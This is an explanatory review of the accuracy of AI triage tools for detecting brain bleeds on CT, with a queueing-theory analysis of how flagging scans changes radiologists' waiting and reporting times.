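Emory's own result corresponds to about 70% of bleeds being small. By the same formula, a company could get the 93.6% from the clearance with software no better than Emory's if 11% of the bleeds in its test set were small. The formula treats all small bleeds as equally hard to find, although those at one hospital may mostly measure 8 mm and those at another 2 mm.

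Bleed size affects CINA's accuracy even more sharply. *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (McLouth, Elstrott and colleagues, 2021) tested CINA on 814 American scans and produced the accuracy figures on its label. Two of the investigators worked for Avicenna.AI, which makes CINA. The tool flagged all 177 bleeds of 5 ml or more, but only 56 of the 78 smaller ones (71.8%). The tools in Seoul also missed only small bleeds.

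By a rough calculation from those figures, bleed size alone could explain CINA's 75.6% sensitivity in the veterans' teleradiology service only if about 87% of the veterans' bleeds were smaller than 5 ml. The share in the label test was 31%. A share of 87% is possible but high, so other causes probably contributed.

### Age of the bleed

Blood fades on CT as it ages, and at Emory the tool flagged 86.8% of acute bleeds but 69.2% of subacute ones (roughly days to weeks old) and 66.8% of chronic ones. Given the overall sensitivity of 81.5%, a little over a quarter of the bleeds must have been subacute or chronic. Counting only acute bleeds would narrow the 12-percentage-point gap between Emory's overall sensitivity and the clearance figure by about five points.

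Counting only acute bleeds can be reasonable, since companies often seek clearance for those alone. The indications for CuraRad-ICH, which Innolitics reproduces, mention only "acute intracranial hemorrhage". An old subdural haematoma is usually less urgent than a fresh one, so a missed flag matters less for triage. But a radiologist who expects an unflagged scan to contain no blood will sometimes be wrong.

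Viz ICH did much worse on older blood in *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis*, although the groups were small. It flagged 98% of 118 acute bleeds in the brain tissue and 11 of 16 subacute ones. It also flagged 92% of 36 acute subarachnoid bleeds and 4 of 10 subacute ones. It found only 3 of 9 chronic subdural bleeds, the same proportion that Aidoc's tool found in the Swiss series by Seyam and colleagues.

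Emory's figure for chronic bleeds is twice as high, possibly because old collections often contain some fresh blood and reports may describe these as chronic. Viz ICH flagged 83% of 40 subdurals of mixed age.

### Type and location

The tools find bleeding in the brain tissue more reliably than subdural or subarachnoid bleeding. The table compares results for CINA and Viz ICH with pooled results for commercial tools. The pooled results come from a meta-analysis, *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, which combined four to six studies for each type of bleed.

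| Type of bleed | CINA | Viz ICH | Commercial tools, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intraparenchymal | 92.9% | 94% | 94.8% |
| Intraventricular | 100% | 44% | 88.4% |
| Subdural | 94.3% (with epidural) | 83% | 83.5% |
| Epidural | – | – | 84.5% |
| Subarachnoid | 89.9% | 79% | 83.6% |

Detection rates for intraventricular bleeds range from 44% to 100%, partly because the groups are small. Viz ICH was tested on 16 of these bleeds, nine of them subacute, and CINA on 23. The counting method also affects the results, because a triage tool gives one flag for the whole scan. If a large haematoma has leaked into the ventricles, the ventricular bleed counts as detected even if only the haematoma triggered the flag. McLouth and colleagues counted such patients under every type of bleed they had. At Emory, the tool flagged 96% of intraventricular bleeds, including all of those that involved several ventricles.

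For the same reason, the tools are more likely to flag scans with blood in several places. The Emory tool flagged 93.6% of scans with bleeding in more than one compartment and 77.8% of those with bleeding in only one.

A bleed's location affects accuracy most at the brain's surface. Among bleeds outside the brain tissue, the tool flagged 77% of those confined to the convexity and 93% of those that also involved the falx or tentorium. It flagged 86.8% of subarachnoid bleeds limited to the convexity and 94.6% of diffuse ones. Among bleeds within the brain tissue, it did worst on those in the occipital lobe, at the back of the head, flagging 78% of them.

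These effects overlap. A bleed confined to the convexity is in one compartment and is often small, and many old subdurals are also found there. Chavoshi and colleagues report each comparison separately, so it is unclear how much location matters when bleeds are the same size and age. Adding the differences together would overstate their combined effect.

### Earlier surgery and stroke treatment

Brain surgery leaves metal, thickened dura and pockets of old blood, all of which can cause the software to make errors. Voter and colleagues found that Aidoc's tool was less accurate after such surgery, but the size of the effect is poorly known. The Emory series excluded postoperative bleeds. In *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software for intracranial haemorrhage*, the Australian series, postoperative thickening of the dura caused 6 of 40 false flags, and 4 of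 the 30 missed bleeds were postoperative. Those counts do not give an error rate without the total number of operated patients.

*Impact of Patient's Risk Factors on the Performance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection* (Nada, Altes and Gaballah, 2024) examined 5,600 patients at the University of Missouri. It reports that the software's results correlated with age, a history of trauma and earlier brain surgery, even after adjustment for other risk factors. This correlation does not establish that accuracy differs between these groups, because patients with these risk factors have more bleeds and even a perfect tool would flag them more often. Showing an effect on accuracy would require comparing sensitivity and specificity between the groups.

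*AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* (Endler, Ouaret and colleagues, 2026) tested Aidoc's tool in Salzburg on 495 scans taken within 48 hours of a procedure to reopen a blocked artery from the inside. Sensitivity was 95.9%. Specificity was 84.6%, so the tool falsely flagged 15.4% of clear scans, compared with 1% to 6% in the emergency series of the same product.

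Brain tissue that has died from lack of blood looks dark on CT, which makes normal structures beside it look bright by comparison. Of the 46 false flags, 19 were due to blood vessels and 12 to surviving brain tissue in or near the dead area. Iodine dye left over from the procedure can also look like blood. The neuroradiologist in *Assessment of commercially available artificial intelligence software for differentiating hemorrhage from contrast* needed dual-energy CT, which scans at two X-ray energies, to tell them apart. The high sensitivity in Salzburg may be slightly inflated because the reviewers who set the reference standard knew the tool's findings.

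### Patients' age, sex and background

A patient's age appears to affect false alarms more than missed bleeds. In the study by McLouth and colleagues, CINA's sensitivity was 89.2% in adults under 40 and 92.9% in those over 70, a difference of one or two bleeds in the younger group. But CINA falsely flagged none of the 131 clear scans of people under 40, compared with 12 of the 355 clear scans of older people. At the older patients' rate, the younger group would have had four or five false alarms, and the probability of having none is about 1%. Calcium deposits and other age-related changes are a likely cause, as they were in the Danish series by Antulov and colleagues.

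CINA's sensitivity was similar in men (93.6%) and women (91.4%). Pettet, West and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, tested qER on 1,315 scans from 44 British hospitals and found no association between errors and either age or sex. However, their estimate for sex is too imprecise to rule out a large difference. The confidence interval for the odds of an error in women runs from about a third of the odds in men to seven times the odds in men. Several of the investigators worked for qER's maker.

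The figures behind the largest reported gap between social groups contain an arithmetical error. Trang and colleagues report a PPV of 69.7% for patients who were not Hispanic or Latino and 95.4% for those who were. They base the 95.4% on 437 flags, but 1,490 of the study's 1,618 flags were for patients who were not Hispanic or Latino, which leaves only 128. If all 128 were for Hispanic or Latino patients, 102 were correct, a PPV of about 80%.

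PPV also differed by insurance. It was 69.9% for patients with Medicare or Medicaid (US public insurance) and 66.5% for those with private insurance, which implies about 80% for everyone else. Differences in prevalence could explain this, as they could the gaps by sex and race.

### Emergency, inpatient and outpatient scans

The Australian hospital had the largest differences between settings. Aidoc's tool was less sensitive in emergency patients (82.1%) than in inpatients, and least sensitive in outpatients, where it found 7 of 13 bleeds (53.8%). The confidence interval for outpatients runs from 25% to 81%, so the true sensitivity could be close to that in the emergency department. Four of the six bleeds missed in outpatients were subacute, which suggests that the age of the bleeds affected sensitivity more than the setting did.

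Many inpatient scans are repeats to follow a known bleed, so they contain a lot of blood for the software to find. Radiologists learn little from a flag on such a scan. After the Australian radiologists raised this problem, Aidoc added a "follow-up" label for patients the software had already flagged in the previous seven days.

These repeat scans can dominate a hospital's results. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* (Ginat, 2021) covered 8,723 scans at the University of Chicago. Aidoc's tool flagged 41% of inpatient scans, 9% of outpatient scans and 6% of emergency scans. Its overall PPV of 85.9% mostly reflects inpatient scans, which made up four-fifths of the flags.

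The PPV was probably much lower for emergency patients than for inpatients. If the overall sensitivity of 88.4% and specificity of 96.1% applied in every setting, the flagging rates would imply a PPV of about 95% for inpatients and 31% for emergency patients. The emergency estimate depends heavily on the assumed specificity and would rise to about 66% if specificity were 98%.

### Injury, neurological complaints and time of day

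In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, Damar, Yaman and Gokdemir (July 2026) tested hStroke, from the Turkish company Hevi AI, on 375 emergency patients at a hospital in Mardin, Turkey, and compared them by complaint and by shift. hStroke is not among the FDA-cleared products that Weissflog and colleagues had identified by March 2025, so it serves here only as a comparison. In the study, 62.7% of the patients had bleeds, far more than in an ordinary emergency department.

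| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Neurological complaint | 94.8% | 86.7% |
| Injury | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Day shift | 94.8% | 91.2% |
| Evening shift | 93.3% | 89.7% |
| Night shift | 91.4% | 87.1% |
| All patients | 94.0% | 87.9% |

Sensitivity is plausibly lower after injuries, because injuries often cause thin bleeds at the brain's surface, while patients with neurological complaints are more likely to have a large bleed in the brain tissue. In Poitiers, qER had lower sensitivity after minor injuries than after major ones. Damar and colleagues had no category for subarachnoid blood, although it is common after head injuries and tools often miss it.

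The figures for the two complaints also do not match the study's totals. Given the number of bleeds in each group, they imply about 19 missed bleeds (the study reports 14) and 12 or 13 false alarms (the study reports 17). The difference between injuries and neurological complaints may be real, but its size is uncertain.

The evidence for a decline at night is even weaker. The night group had 96 patients. If bleeds were as common among them as in the whole study, about 60 had one, and the fall in sensitivity from 94.8% to 91.4% means two extra missed bleeds. Damar and colleagues call the shift results exploratory and estimate that the night group gave them a 74% chance of detecting a difference of this size, but a standard calculation puts the chance below 20%. The specificities by shift are also inconsistent with the overall specificity, because matching it would require more night scans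 without a bleed than there were night patients.

Software does not tire, so any real decline in accuracy at night would have to come from the scans or the reference standard. Damar and colleagues suggest that night patients are more complex and their images contain more artefacts. The radiologists may also have made more mistakes at night. A single radiologist on duty wrote each reference report, so these mistakes would usually be counted as software errors.

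### Scanners and image quality

Slice thickness could affect accuracy because each point in a CT image shows an average through the depth of the slice. If a flat, 2 mm layer of blood measuring 70 HU lies within a 5 mm slice of brain measuring 35 HU, the image shows 49 HU there, leaving less than half the original contrast with the brain. A 1 mm slice could show the blood at its full brightness.

The measured effect of slice thickness is small or uncertain. CINA flagged all 23 bleeds on slices thinner than 2.5 mm and 90.5% of those on thicker slices. If thickness made no difference, CINA would still flag all 23 by chance about one time in ten. CuraRad-ICH also did slightly better on thinner slices in its clearance test, but the difference was not significant.

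McLouth and colleagues compared scanner makers as well. Their scans came from 41 models.

| Scanner maker | Bleeds flagged | Sensitivity | Clear scans | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE | 89 of 97 | 91.8% | 106 | 98.1% |
| Philips | 54 of 64 | 84.4% | 397 | 97.7% |
| Siemens | 58 of 60 | 96.7% | 30 | 90.0% |
| Canon | 32 of 34 | 94.1% | 26 | 100% |

Sensitivity was lowest on Philips scanners, and a gap that large between Philips and the other three combined would arise by chance about 4% of the time. But Philips was singled out because it was the lowest of four, so chance is a more likely explanation than the 4% implies. The Siemens specificity is based on only three false flags.

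The lower sensitivity on Philips scans may also reflect the hospital that many of them came from. Half of all the scans came from the University of California, Irvine, and the other half from vRAD, a teleradiology company that serves hospitals across the country. Based on the counts, at least 206 of the 397 clear Philips scans came from Irvine, and probably more. Avicenna.AI had trained CINA entirely on vRAD's scans. The lower sensitivity could therefore come from the Philips images, from Irvine's patients or from the lack of Irvine scans in the training data.

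Patient movement had a clearer effect on qER. Pettet and colleagues attributed 21 of its 69 false flags (30%) to movement, more than to any other cause, and qER's maker warns users about scans affected by it. Neither the Wisconsin nor the Stockholm study found that poor images were an important cause of errors by Aidoc's tool, so sensitivity to movement may differ between products.

A hospital's image settings can also prevent the software from analysing a scan. Weissflog and colleagues, who identify the University of Missouri's tool as Aidoc's, report that it did not analyse 1,231 scans there. Some had protocol names that the software did not recognise, and others were available only in a reconstruction that sharpens bone. According to Ginat, Aidoc developed its tool using only soft-tissue reconstructions, from nine sites and 17 scanner models. The 1,231 scans seem to be separate from the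 5,600 in the accuracy figures, which would make them 18% of the combined total. If bleeds were as common in the unanalysed scans as in the others, the tool flagged about 73% of all bleeds rather than 89%.

A tool built into the scanner can avoid some of these problems. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* reports that one such tool processed 432 of 435 scans. The paper's abstract does not mention FDA clearance.

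### Separating the scanner from the hospital

Most studies cannot separate the effect of the scanner from that of the hospital. The Danish and Salzburg studies each used a single Siemens scanner, and Pedrini and colleagues used two in Geneva. The Viz ICH series used only GE scanners, and the Turkish study used one Toshiba. If a tool does badly in one of these hospitals, the cause could be the scanner, its settings or the patients.

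Studying more sites or scanners shows how accuracy varies only if researchers report results for each one. Ginat reports a single accuracy figure for all nine scanners. Pettet and colleagues do not report accuracy by hospital for their 44 sites, which averaged two or three bleeds each, too few for a useful estimate.

A more informative test would compare different images of the same patients. The Stockholm hospital already reconstructs each head CT at several slice thicknesses, so researchers there could run a tool on the thin and thick versions of the same scan. Any difference in its flags would then be due to the images alone. The effect of the scanner's maker is harder to test, because researchers would have to scan patients twice or compare similar patients within hospitals that use scanners from several makers.

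## How a flag changes waiting times: the queueing model

A correct flag saves time only if the scan would otherwise have waited. When the worklist is almost empty, the radiologist opens every scan within minutes and reordering changes little. On a busy night, a flag can move a scan past several others. FDA scientists built a model called QuCAD to calculate how much time this saves. *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version, which uses queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines.

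### How the model works

In QuCAD, a new scan is equally likely to arrive in any minute, however long ago the last one came. Reading times follow an exponential distribution, in which many are short and a few are very long. Without a tool, radiologists read scans in order of arrival, except when a doctor interrupts with an urgent case. With a tool, they read flagged scans before unflagged ones, in order of arrival within each group.

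The waits depend mainly on traffic intensity, the share of the radiologists' capacity that the incoming scans take up. If λ scans arrive per minute, each takes T minutes to read on average, and N radiologists are on duty, the traffic intensity is

$$\rho = \frac{\lambda T}{N}$$

For example, if 4.8 scans arrive per hour and each takes 10 minutes to read, a single radiologist has 48 minutes of reading per hour, so ρ is 48/60, or 0.8. If ρ is 1 or more, the queue keeps growing.

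The share of scans that the tool flags, q, depends on prevalence (π), sensitivity and specificity:

$$q = \pi \times \text{Se} + (1 - \pi)(1 - \text{Sp})$$

Flagged scans alone therefore produce a traffic intensity of $\rho_+ = q\rho$.

Thompson and colleagues both calculated and simulated the waiting times, and the results agreed. The calculation gives the probability of each possible number of waiting scans. Having several radiologists and priority levels creates too many combinations to track, so the calculation groups all those in which higher-priority scans keep every radiologist busy. The simulation sends about 2,000 patients through two copies of the same department, one with the tool and one without, and repeats this 200 times.

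### One radiologist on a busy night

The simplest version of the model, set out by Thompson and colleagues in 2023, assumes one radiologist, equal reading times for scans with and without a bleed, and no interruptions by doctors. Suppose the radiologist takes 10 minutes per scan on average, traffic intensity is 0.8 and 10% of scans show a bleed. Suppose also that the tool has a sensitivity of 93.6% and a specificity of 93.4%, the averages of the figures on the labels of 12 cleared bleed tools.

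Without the tool, the average number of scans in the department, including the one on the radiologist's screen, is ρ/(1 − ρ), or 4. By Little's law, this number equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time a scan spends there. At 4.8 scans per hour, a scan therefore spends 50 minutes there on average, 40 waiting and 10 being read. Patients with a bleed wait as long as anyone else. Waits vary widely. The radiologist opens one scan in five immediately, but one in 14 waits more than two hours.

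The tool flags 15.3% of scans. Out of every 1,000, that is 94 with a bleed and 59 without, and $\rho_+$ is 0.122.

QuCAD assumes that the radiologist breaks off an unflagged scan as soon as a flagged one arrives, and later resumes where they stopped. A flagged scan then waits only for other flagged scans:

$$W_+ = \frac{\rho_+ T}{1 - \rho_+} = 1.4 \text{ minutes}$$

An unflagged scan waits for the scans ahead of it and for any flagged ones that arrive later:

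$$W_- = \frac{T}{1 - \rho}\left(\rho + \frac{\rho_+}{1 - \rho_+}\right) = 47 \text{ minutes}$$

This includes 1.4 minutes of interruptions after the radiologist has first opened the scan. Patients with a bleed are mostly in the flagged group, but those the tool misses are in the other, so their average wait is

$$W_D = \text{Se} \times W_+ + (1 - \text{Se}) \times W_- = 4.3 \text{ minutes}$$

The tool therefore saves them about 36 minutes on average. Thompson and colleagues' chart shows the same saving for a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 89%, the averages for 82 cleared triage tools of all kinds. Their text gives a saving of about an hour at this traffic intensity, which cannot be right because patients wait only 40 minutes without the tool.

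Many radiologists would rather finish the scan in hand before opening a flagged one. The standard formulas for this case, from Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Queue with priorities*, become

$$W_+ = \frac{\rho T}{1 - \rho_+} = 9.1 \text{ minutes}, \qquad W_- = \frac{\rho T}{(1 - \rho_+)(1 - \rho)} = 45.6 \text{ minutes}$$

Of the 9.1 minutes, 8 are the average time until the radiologist finishes the current scan (ρT). Patients with a bleed now wait 11.4 minutes on average, still about 29 minutes less than without the tool.

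The formulas in the 2025 paper by Mastrianni and colleagues differ from these. Their equations 2 and 3 are meant for a radiologist who finishes the current scan first, but have the form for one who interrupts it, and would give 1.4 and 47 minutes. They cite *Effects of the Queue Discipline on System Performance* (2023), a freight transport article that makes the same mistake. The error probably did not affect their results. By the standard formulas, interrupting the current scan saves 1/ρ times as much time as finishing it first, or 1.25 times as much at a traffic intensity of 0.8, and Mastrianni and colleagues report the same ratio.

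### Backlog, staffing and accuracy

The table shows average waits in minutes for the same radiologist and tool at different traffic intensities. The last column assumes that the radiologist interrupts the current case to read a flagged one.

| Traffic intensity | Everyone, without the tool | Patients with a bleed, if the radiologist breaks off | Patients with a bleed, if the radiologist finishes the scan in hand | Patients whose bleed the tool misses |
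|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.5 | 5.8 | 11.7 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 4.3 | 11.4 | 47 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 8.3 | 16.4 | 106 |

At a traffic intensity of 0.3, a perfect tool could save at most 4.3 minutes. This tool saves 3.5 minutes if the radiologist interrupts the current read, and about 1 minute otherwise. At an intensity of 0.9, it saves more than an hour in both cases.

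A second radiologist would reduce waits more than the tool does. With the same number of scans, traffic intensity would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 and the average wait from 40 minutes to 1.9. Patients with a bleed wait 4.3 minutes with the tool, whereas the shorter average wait would apply to everyone, including patients whose bleed the tool would have missed. But the hospital would have to pay another radiologist's salary, so a tool makes most sense where the queue is long and the hospital cannot hire anyone.

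The lower accuracy measured in hospitals reduces the saving only moderately. With the sensitivity and specificity of Aidoc's tool in Geneva (84% and 94.4%), patients with a bleed would wait 8.4 minutes on average instead of 4.3. With those of Rapid ICH 1.0 in Denmark (87.3% and 74%), they would wait 10.3 minutes. Rapid ICH's many false flags would mainly affect other patients, since unflagged scans would wait 57 minutes. A tool that flagged every scan would save no time, because the radiologist would again read scans in order of arrival.

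Thompson and colleagues found that prevalence had only a small effect on the saving at a traffic intensity of 0.8. The saving also stayed about the same when half of all scans were urgent cases for which doctors interrupted the radiologist, probably because those interruptions cause similar delays with and without the tool. The tool saves somewhat more time if scans without the condition take longer to read than scans with it. Head CTs that show a haemorrhage usually take longer to read than those that don't, so the example may slightly overstate the saving.

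### Patients who wait longer

Reordering the worklist does not make anyone read faster. Encyclopedia of Mathematics explains that, under Kleinrock's conservation law, the average wait, weighted by the reading work in each group, is the same in any order. The law covers radiologists who finish the scan in hand, but in this example the average stays at 40 minutes even if they interrupt a scan to read a flagged one. Out of 1,000 scans, the 153 flagged ones each wait 38.6 minutes less and the other 847 each wait 7 minutes more, so the total time saved and the total time added are both about 5,900 minutes.

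Some of those 847 patients have a bleed. The tool misses 6.4% of bleeds, and the patients whose bleeds it misses wait 47 minutes instead of 40. They account for about 70% of all the time that patients with a bleed still spend waiting. The average wait for patients with a bleed is 4.3 minutes, but most wait about a minute and a few wait about 47 minutes.

The extra 7 minutes may rarely matter, since the tools mostly miss small bleeds. But the delay grows with the backlog, and at a traffic intensity of 0.9 it adds 16 minutes to a wait of an hour and a half.

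Patients with another urgent condition, such as a tumour pressing on the brain, also wait 7 minutes longer unless the tool flags their scans by mistake. The delay is smaller in a mixed worklist, where the tool analyses only some of the scans. If head CTs made up a fifth of the queue and every scan took 10 minutes to read, the tool would flag 3% of the queue and unflagged scans would wait 41.3 minutes, about a minute longer than before.

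### What the model assumes

QuCAD assumes that radiologists act on every flag immediately. If they acted on only half of the flags, chosen at random, the average time saved for patients with a bleed would fall from 36 minutes to about 17. This could easily happen where the software only shows a mark or a pop-up and leaves the scan in its place in the queue.

The model also assumes that flags do not change reading times, although Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that a false flag may make a radiologist search for longer. At the veterans' service, reading slowed by 18 seconds per clear scan. False flags could not explain most of that, but even such a small slowdown would matter in a busy department. If every scan in the example took 18 seconds longer, traffic intensity would rise to 0.824 and the average wait would rise from 40 minutes to 48. The slower reading would delay everyone by more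 than the reordering delays unflagged patients.

The exponential distribution lengthens the waits because a few very long readings delay the scans behind them. If every scan took exactly 10 minutes to read, the average wait without a tool would be 20 minutes instead of 40, and the tool would save patients with a bleed about 18 minutes instead of 36. Real reading times probably fall between these two cases.

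The model also assumes constant traffic intensity, whereas real departments have rushes and lulls. Waits rise so steeply with traffic that the lulls don't make up for the rushes. If a department spent half its time at 0.7 and half at 0.9, long enough for the queue to settle each time, the average scan would wait about an hour, compared with 40 minutes at a steady 0.8. A hospital that enters its average traffic into the model may therefore underestimate both its waits and the time a flag could save.

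### A test on pulmonary embolism

The FDA scientists have compared QuCAD's predictions with hospital records for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs), but not for brain bleeds. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) covers 11,252 chest CT scans at the University of Chicago, 4,694 from before the hospital installed Aidoc's embolism tool and 6,558 from afterwards. The team measured the time from the end of the scan to the first preliminary report for patients who had an embolism.

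| | Before the tool | With the tool | Measured saving (95% confidence interval) | Predicted saving (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 min | 46.7 min | 22.2 min (5.9 to 38.6) | 29.6 min (23.2 to 38.1) |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 min | 42.0 min | 2.8 min (−11.1 to 16.7) | 2.1 min (1.8 to 2.6) |

The tool helped during the day because the department was busiest then. A scan of any kind arrived every 2.17 minutes in working hours and every 3.19 minutes at other times. With three radiologists and an average reading time of a little over 6 minutes, traffic intensity was about 0.95 in working hours and 0.64 outside them. Time of day is therefore not a reliable guide to where a tool will help, since a hospital with one radiologist on at night could have its longest queue then.

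The predictions match the measurements well, but they depend heavily on the number of radiologists, which Thompson and colleagues could not measure. Radiologists in the department told them that three or four were usually available, and the predictions in the table assume three. With four radiologists in working hours, the predicted saving falls almost to zero, which would not have matched the data. With two radiologists outside working hours and slightly fewer scans, it rises to nearly an hour. Thompson and colleagues conclude that small differences in staffing could explain why earlier embolism studies disagreed about whether triage tools save time. This dependence on staffing also makes the match weaker evidence for the model than it first appears.

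The measurements are also uncertain. If the tool worked equally well in both periods, a difference as large as the one between the two measured savings, about 19 minutes, would arise by chance roughly 8% of the time. Thompson and colleagues also had to drop 5,327 of the original 16,579 scans because staff had entered a scan completion time later than the report. This error is most likely when the report is quick, so the remaining scans probably overrepresent slow ones. The period with the tool began around the end of 2019 and included much of the Covid-19 pandemic, which could have changed the number of scans and the staffing.

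QuCAD does not account for most of the turnaround time outside working hours. With three radiologists, queueing theory gives an average wait of about 2.4 minutes. Adding the 12.1 minutes it took to read a scan with an embolism gives a turnaround of about 15 minutes, but the hospital measured 44.8. Scans may have waited the other half-hour while radiologists were teaching, taking phone calls or doing other work. QuCAD can still correctly predict the time a tool saves if the tool does not change this unexplained half-hour, but a hospital should not use the model to predict its total turnaround.

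### Several tools in one worklist

Some hospitals now run several triage tools at once, each moving its own flagged scans ahead. Mastrianni and colleagues extended the model to cover this in a program called multi-QuCAD, which also lets the user choose whether radiologists finish the scan they are reading or interrupt it for a higher-priority one. The program can give all flagged scans the same priority or rank them by the urgency of the flagged condition.

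Their first experiment had a worklist of 30% CT angiograms and 70% non-contrast head CTs. A tool checked the angiograms for blocked arteries, but no tool checked the head CTs for subdural bleeds. At the threshold that saved the most time for patients with a blocked artery, patients with a subdural bleed waited up to about 15 minutes longer than they would have without the tool. As the threshold fell and the tool raised more false alarms, the delay grew to about 50 minutes.

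These delays are long partly because Mastrianni and colleagues assumed that each scan took 30 minutes to read. At their traffic intensity of 0.8, patients would wait two hours even without a tool. Waits in the model are proportional to reading time, so with 10-minute readings the delays would be about 5 and 17 minutes. The 50-minute delay is also unrealistic because it assumes a tool that flags nearly every angiogram, and no hospital would keep using such a tool.

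Adding a second tool, for subdural bleeds, meant that patients with those bleeds waited less than they would have without any tools, instead of longer. It hardly affected patients with a blocked artery. The third experiment added patients with a subarachnoid bleed, which neither tool was designed to detect. These patients waited considerably longer than they would have without any tools, by about 24 minutes when calculated from the formulas above with the paper's inputs. Ranking the two tools by urgency did not help them, because most of their scans were in the unflagged group either way.

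Cleared bleed tools look for all types of bleeding, so they would not normally leave out subarachnoid patients like this. The experiment applies more directly to urgent conditions for which a hospital has no tool. In the experiment, subarachnoid patients also began to save time when the subdural tool raised enough false alarms, because it mistakenly moved their scans forward.

In May 2026, the FDA added multi-QuCAD to its *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, so that companies can estimate their products' effects and clinicians can explore them in their own departments. Its predictions agree with queueing theory, but Mastrianni and colleagues have not been able to test them against hospital records. To do so, they would need to know every condition on each scan in a worklist and when the scan arrived, was opened and was reported.

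## Measured effects on reporting times

Hospital studies of how much sooner radiologists read flagged scans have reported results ranging from no difference to more than eight hours. Much of that range comes from differences in the patients chosen, the interval timed and the scans used for comparison. Only one of these studies, a small one, randomised which flags radiologists would see. The others compared flagged scans with unflagged ones or with scans from an earlier period.

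### Processing time is not time saved

The simplest way to estimate time saved is to subtract the time the software takes to analyse a scan from the time a radiologist takes to report it. Damar and colleagues found a gap of about 59 minutes for hStroke, a Turkish tool that isn't FDA-cleared. They present this gap as time saved, but it would be just as large if nobody had looked at the software's output.

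The scan of the woman with the headache ended at 02:00, and her preliminary report came at 02:53. If the software finished at 02:01, subtracting that time from the report time gives a saving of 52 minutes. But if the radiologist ignored the flag and opened the scan at 02:40 as before, the true saving was zero. If the flag led the radiologist to open it at 02:10, the report came at 02:23 and the saving was 30 minutes. To measure the saving, researchers have to compare radiologists' report times with and without the flag.

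### Mark or reordering

When a tool flags a scan, hospitals can show a pop-up, mark the scan in the worklist or move it up the list. The best-known comparison of these methods is by O'Neill, Xi and colleagues. *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?*, a commentary by Bhalla and O'Connor (2021), discusses it. In their study, O'Neill, Xi and colleagues followed a busy academic neuroradiology practice that introduced a commercial bleed tool in three phases between September 2017 and March 2019. The tool first showed a pop-up on a side monitor and later marked the scan in the worklist. In the last phase, the practice used the mark to move the scan up the list. The researchers adjusted the times for the state of the queue.

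Neither the pop-up nor the mark changed waiting time or turnaround compared with earlier scans. When the worklist was reordered, the average wait was 12.0 minutes for flagged scans (95% confidence interval 11.1–13.0) and 15.5 minutes for unflagged ones.

That difference of 3.4 minutes slightly overstates how much the tool shortened the wait for flagged scans, because reordering also delays the unflagged ones. If the tool flagged 15% of scans and the overall average wait stayed the same, as the queueing model implies, flagged scans waited about 2.9 minutes less and the others half a minute more. The phases also followed one another over a year and a half, so a change in staff or patients could have contributed to the difference.

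A much larger study of pop-up alerts, *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Savage, Tanwar and colleagues, 2024), also found no reduction in reporting time. It covered 9,954 head CTs of adults at the University of Alabama at Birmingham. From 12 May to 30 June 2021, radiologists read 3,716 scans without Aidoc's tool. From 30 September to 4 December, they read another 6,238 with a pop-up alert for each scan the tool flagged. For scans with a bleed, mean report turnaround was 147.1 minutes without the tool and 149.9 minutes with it (p = 0.11).

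The radiologists' accuracy did not improve either.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Sensitivity | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| Specificity | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| PPV | 99.0% | 97.5% |
| NPV | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Only the fall in specificity was statistically significant (p = 0.004, against a threshold of 0.01 adjusted for testing five measures). Radiologists wrongly reported a bleed on about 2 in every 1,000 clear scans without the tool and about 7 with it. These figures alone can't show whether the radiologists accepted false flags or the autumn scans were harder. Six radiologists set the reference standard, according to AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?*. They reviewed every scan on which the report and the tool disagreed, but only some of the rest.

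Savage and colleagues suggest that the pop-up may have slowed radiologists because it sat outside the worklist, and that expert readers had little room to improve. The second explanation is plausible, since neuroradiologists and emergency radiologists missed only about 10 of 735 bleeds without the tool. But the study did not compare the pop-up with a reordered worklist, or these readers with less experienced ones, so both explanations are conjecture. At least a quarter of the scans were of patients already scanned during the study, which may also have reduced any measured benefit.

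According to Radiology Business, Aidoc objected that radiologists often phone in a bleed at once and finish the written report later, so the tool could save time without changing the turnaround figures. The company also said it had obtained clearance for a newer version in 2022. But better accuracy would do little to shorten waiting times if radiologists did not act on the pop-up.

A randomised trial complicates the case against flagging scans in the worklist. In *A Prospective Randomized Clinical Trial for Measuring Radiology Study Reporting Time*, Wismüller and Stockmaster (2020) ran Aidoc's tool on 620 consecutive head CTs of inpatients and emergency patients at a hospital in Rochester, New York, over 14 days. The tool detected a suspected bleed on 122 scans. The system randomly showed the flag in the worklist for 66 of these and hid it for the other 56. A radiologist who saw no flag couldn't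 tell whether the system had hidden one.

Wismüller and Stockmaster found that doctors received the first report after a mean of 73 minutes when the flag was visible and 132 minutes when it was hidden. They describe a flag in the worklist but no automatic reordering, so the flag alone seems to have saved an average of 59 minutes. Seyam and colleagues cite *Machine Learning and Improved Quality Metrics in Acute Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Davis, Rao and colleagues, 2020) as another study in which marking scans improved report turnaround.

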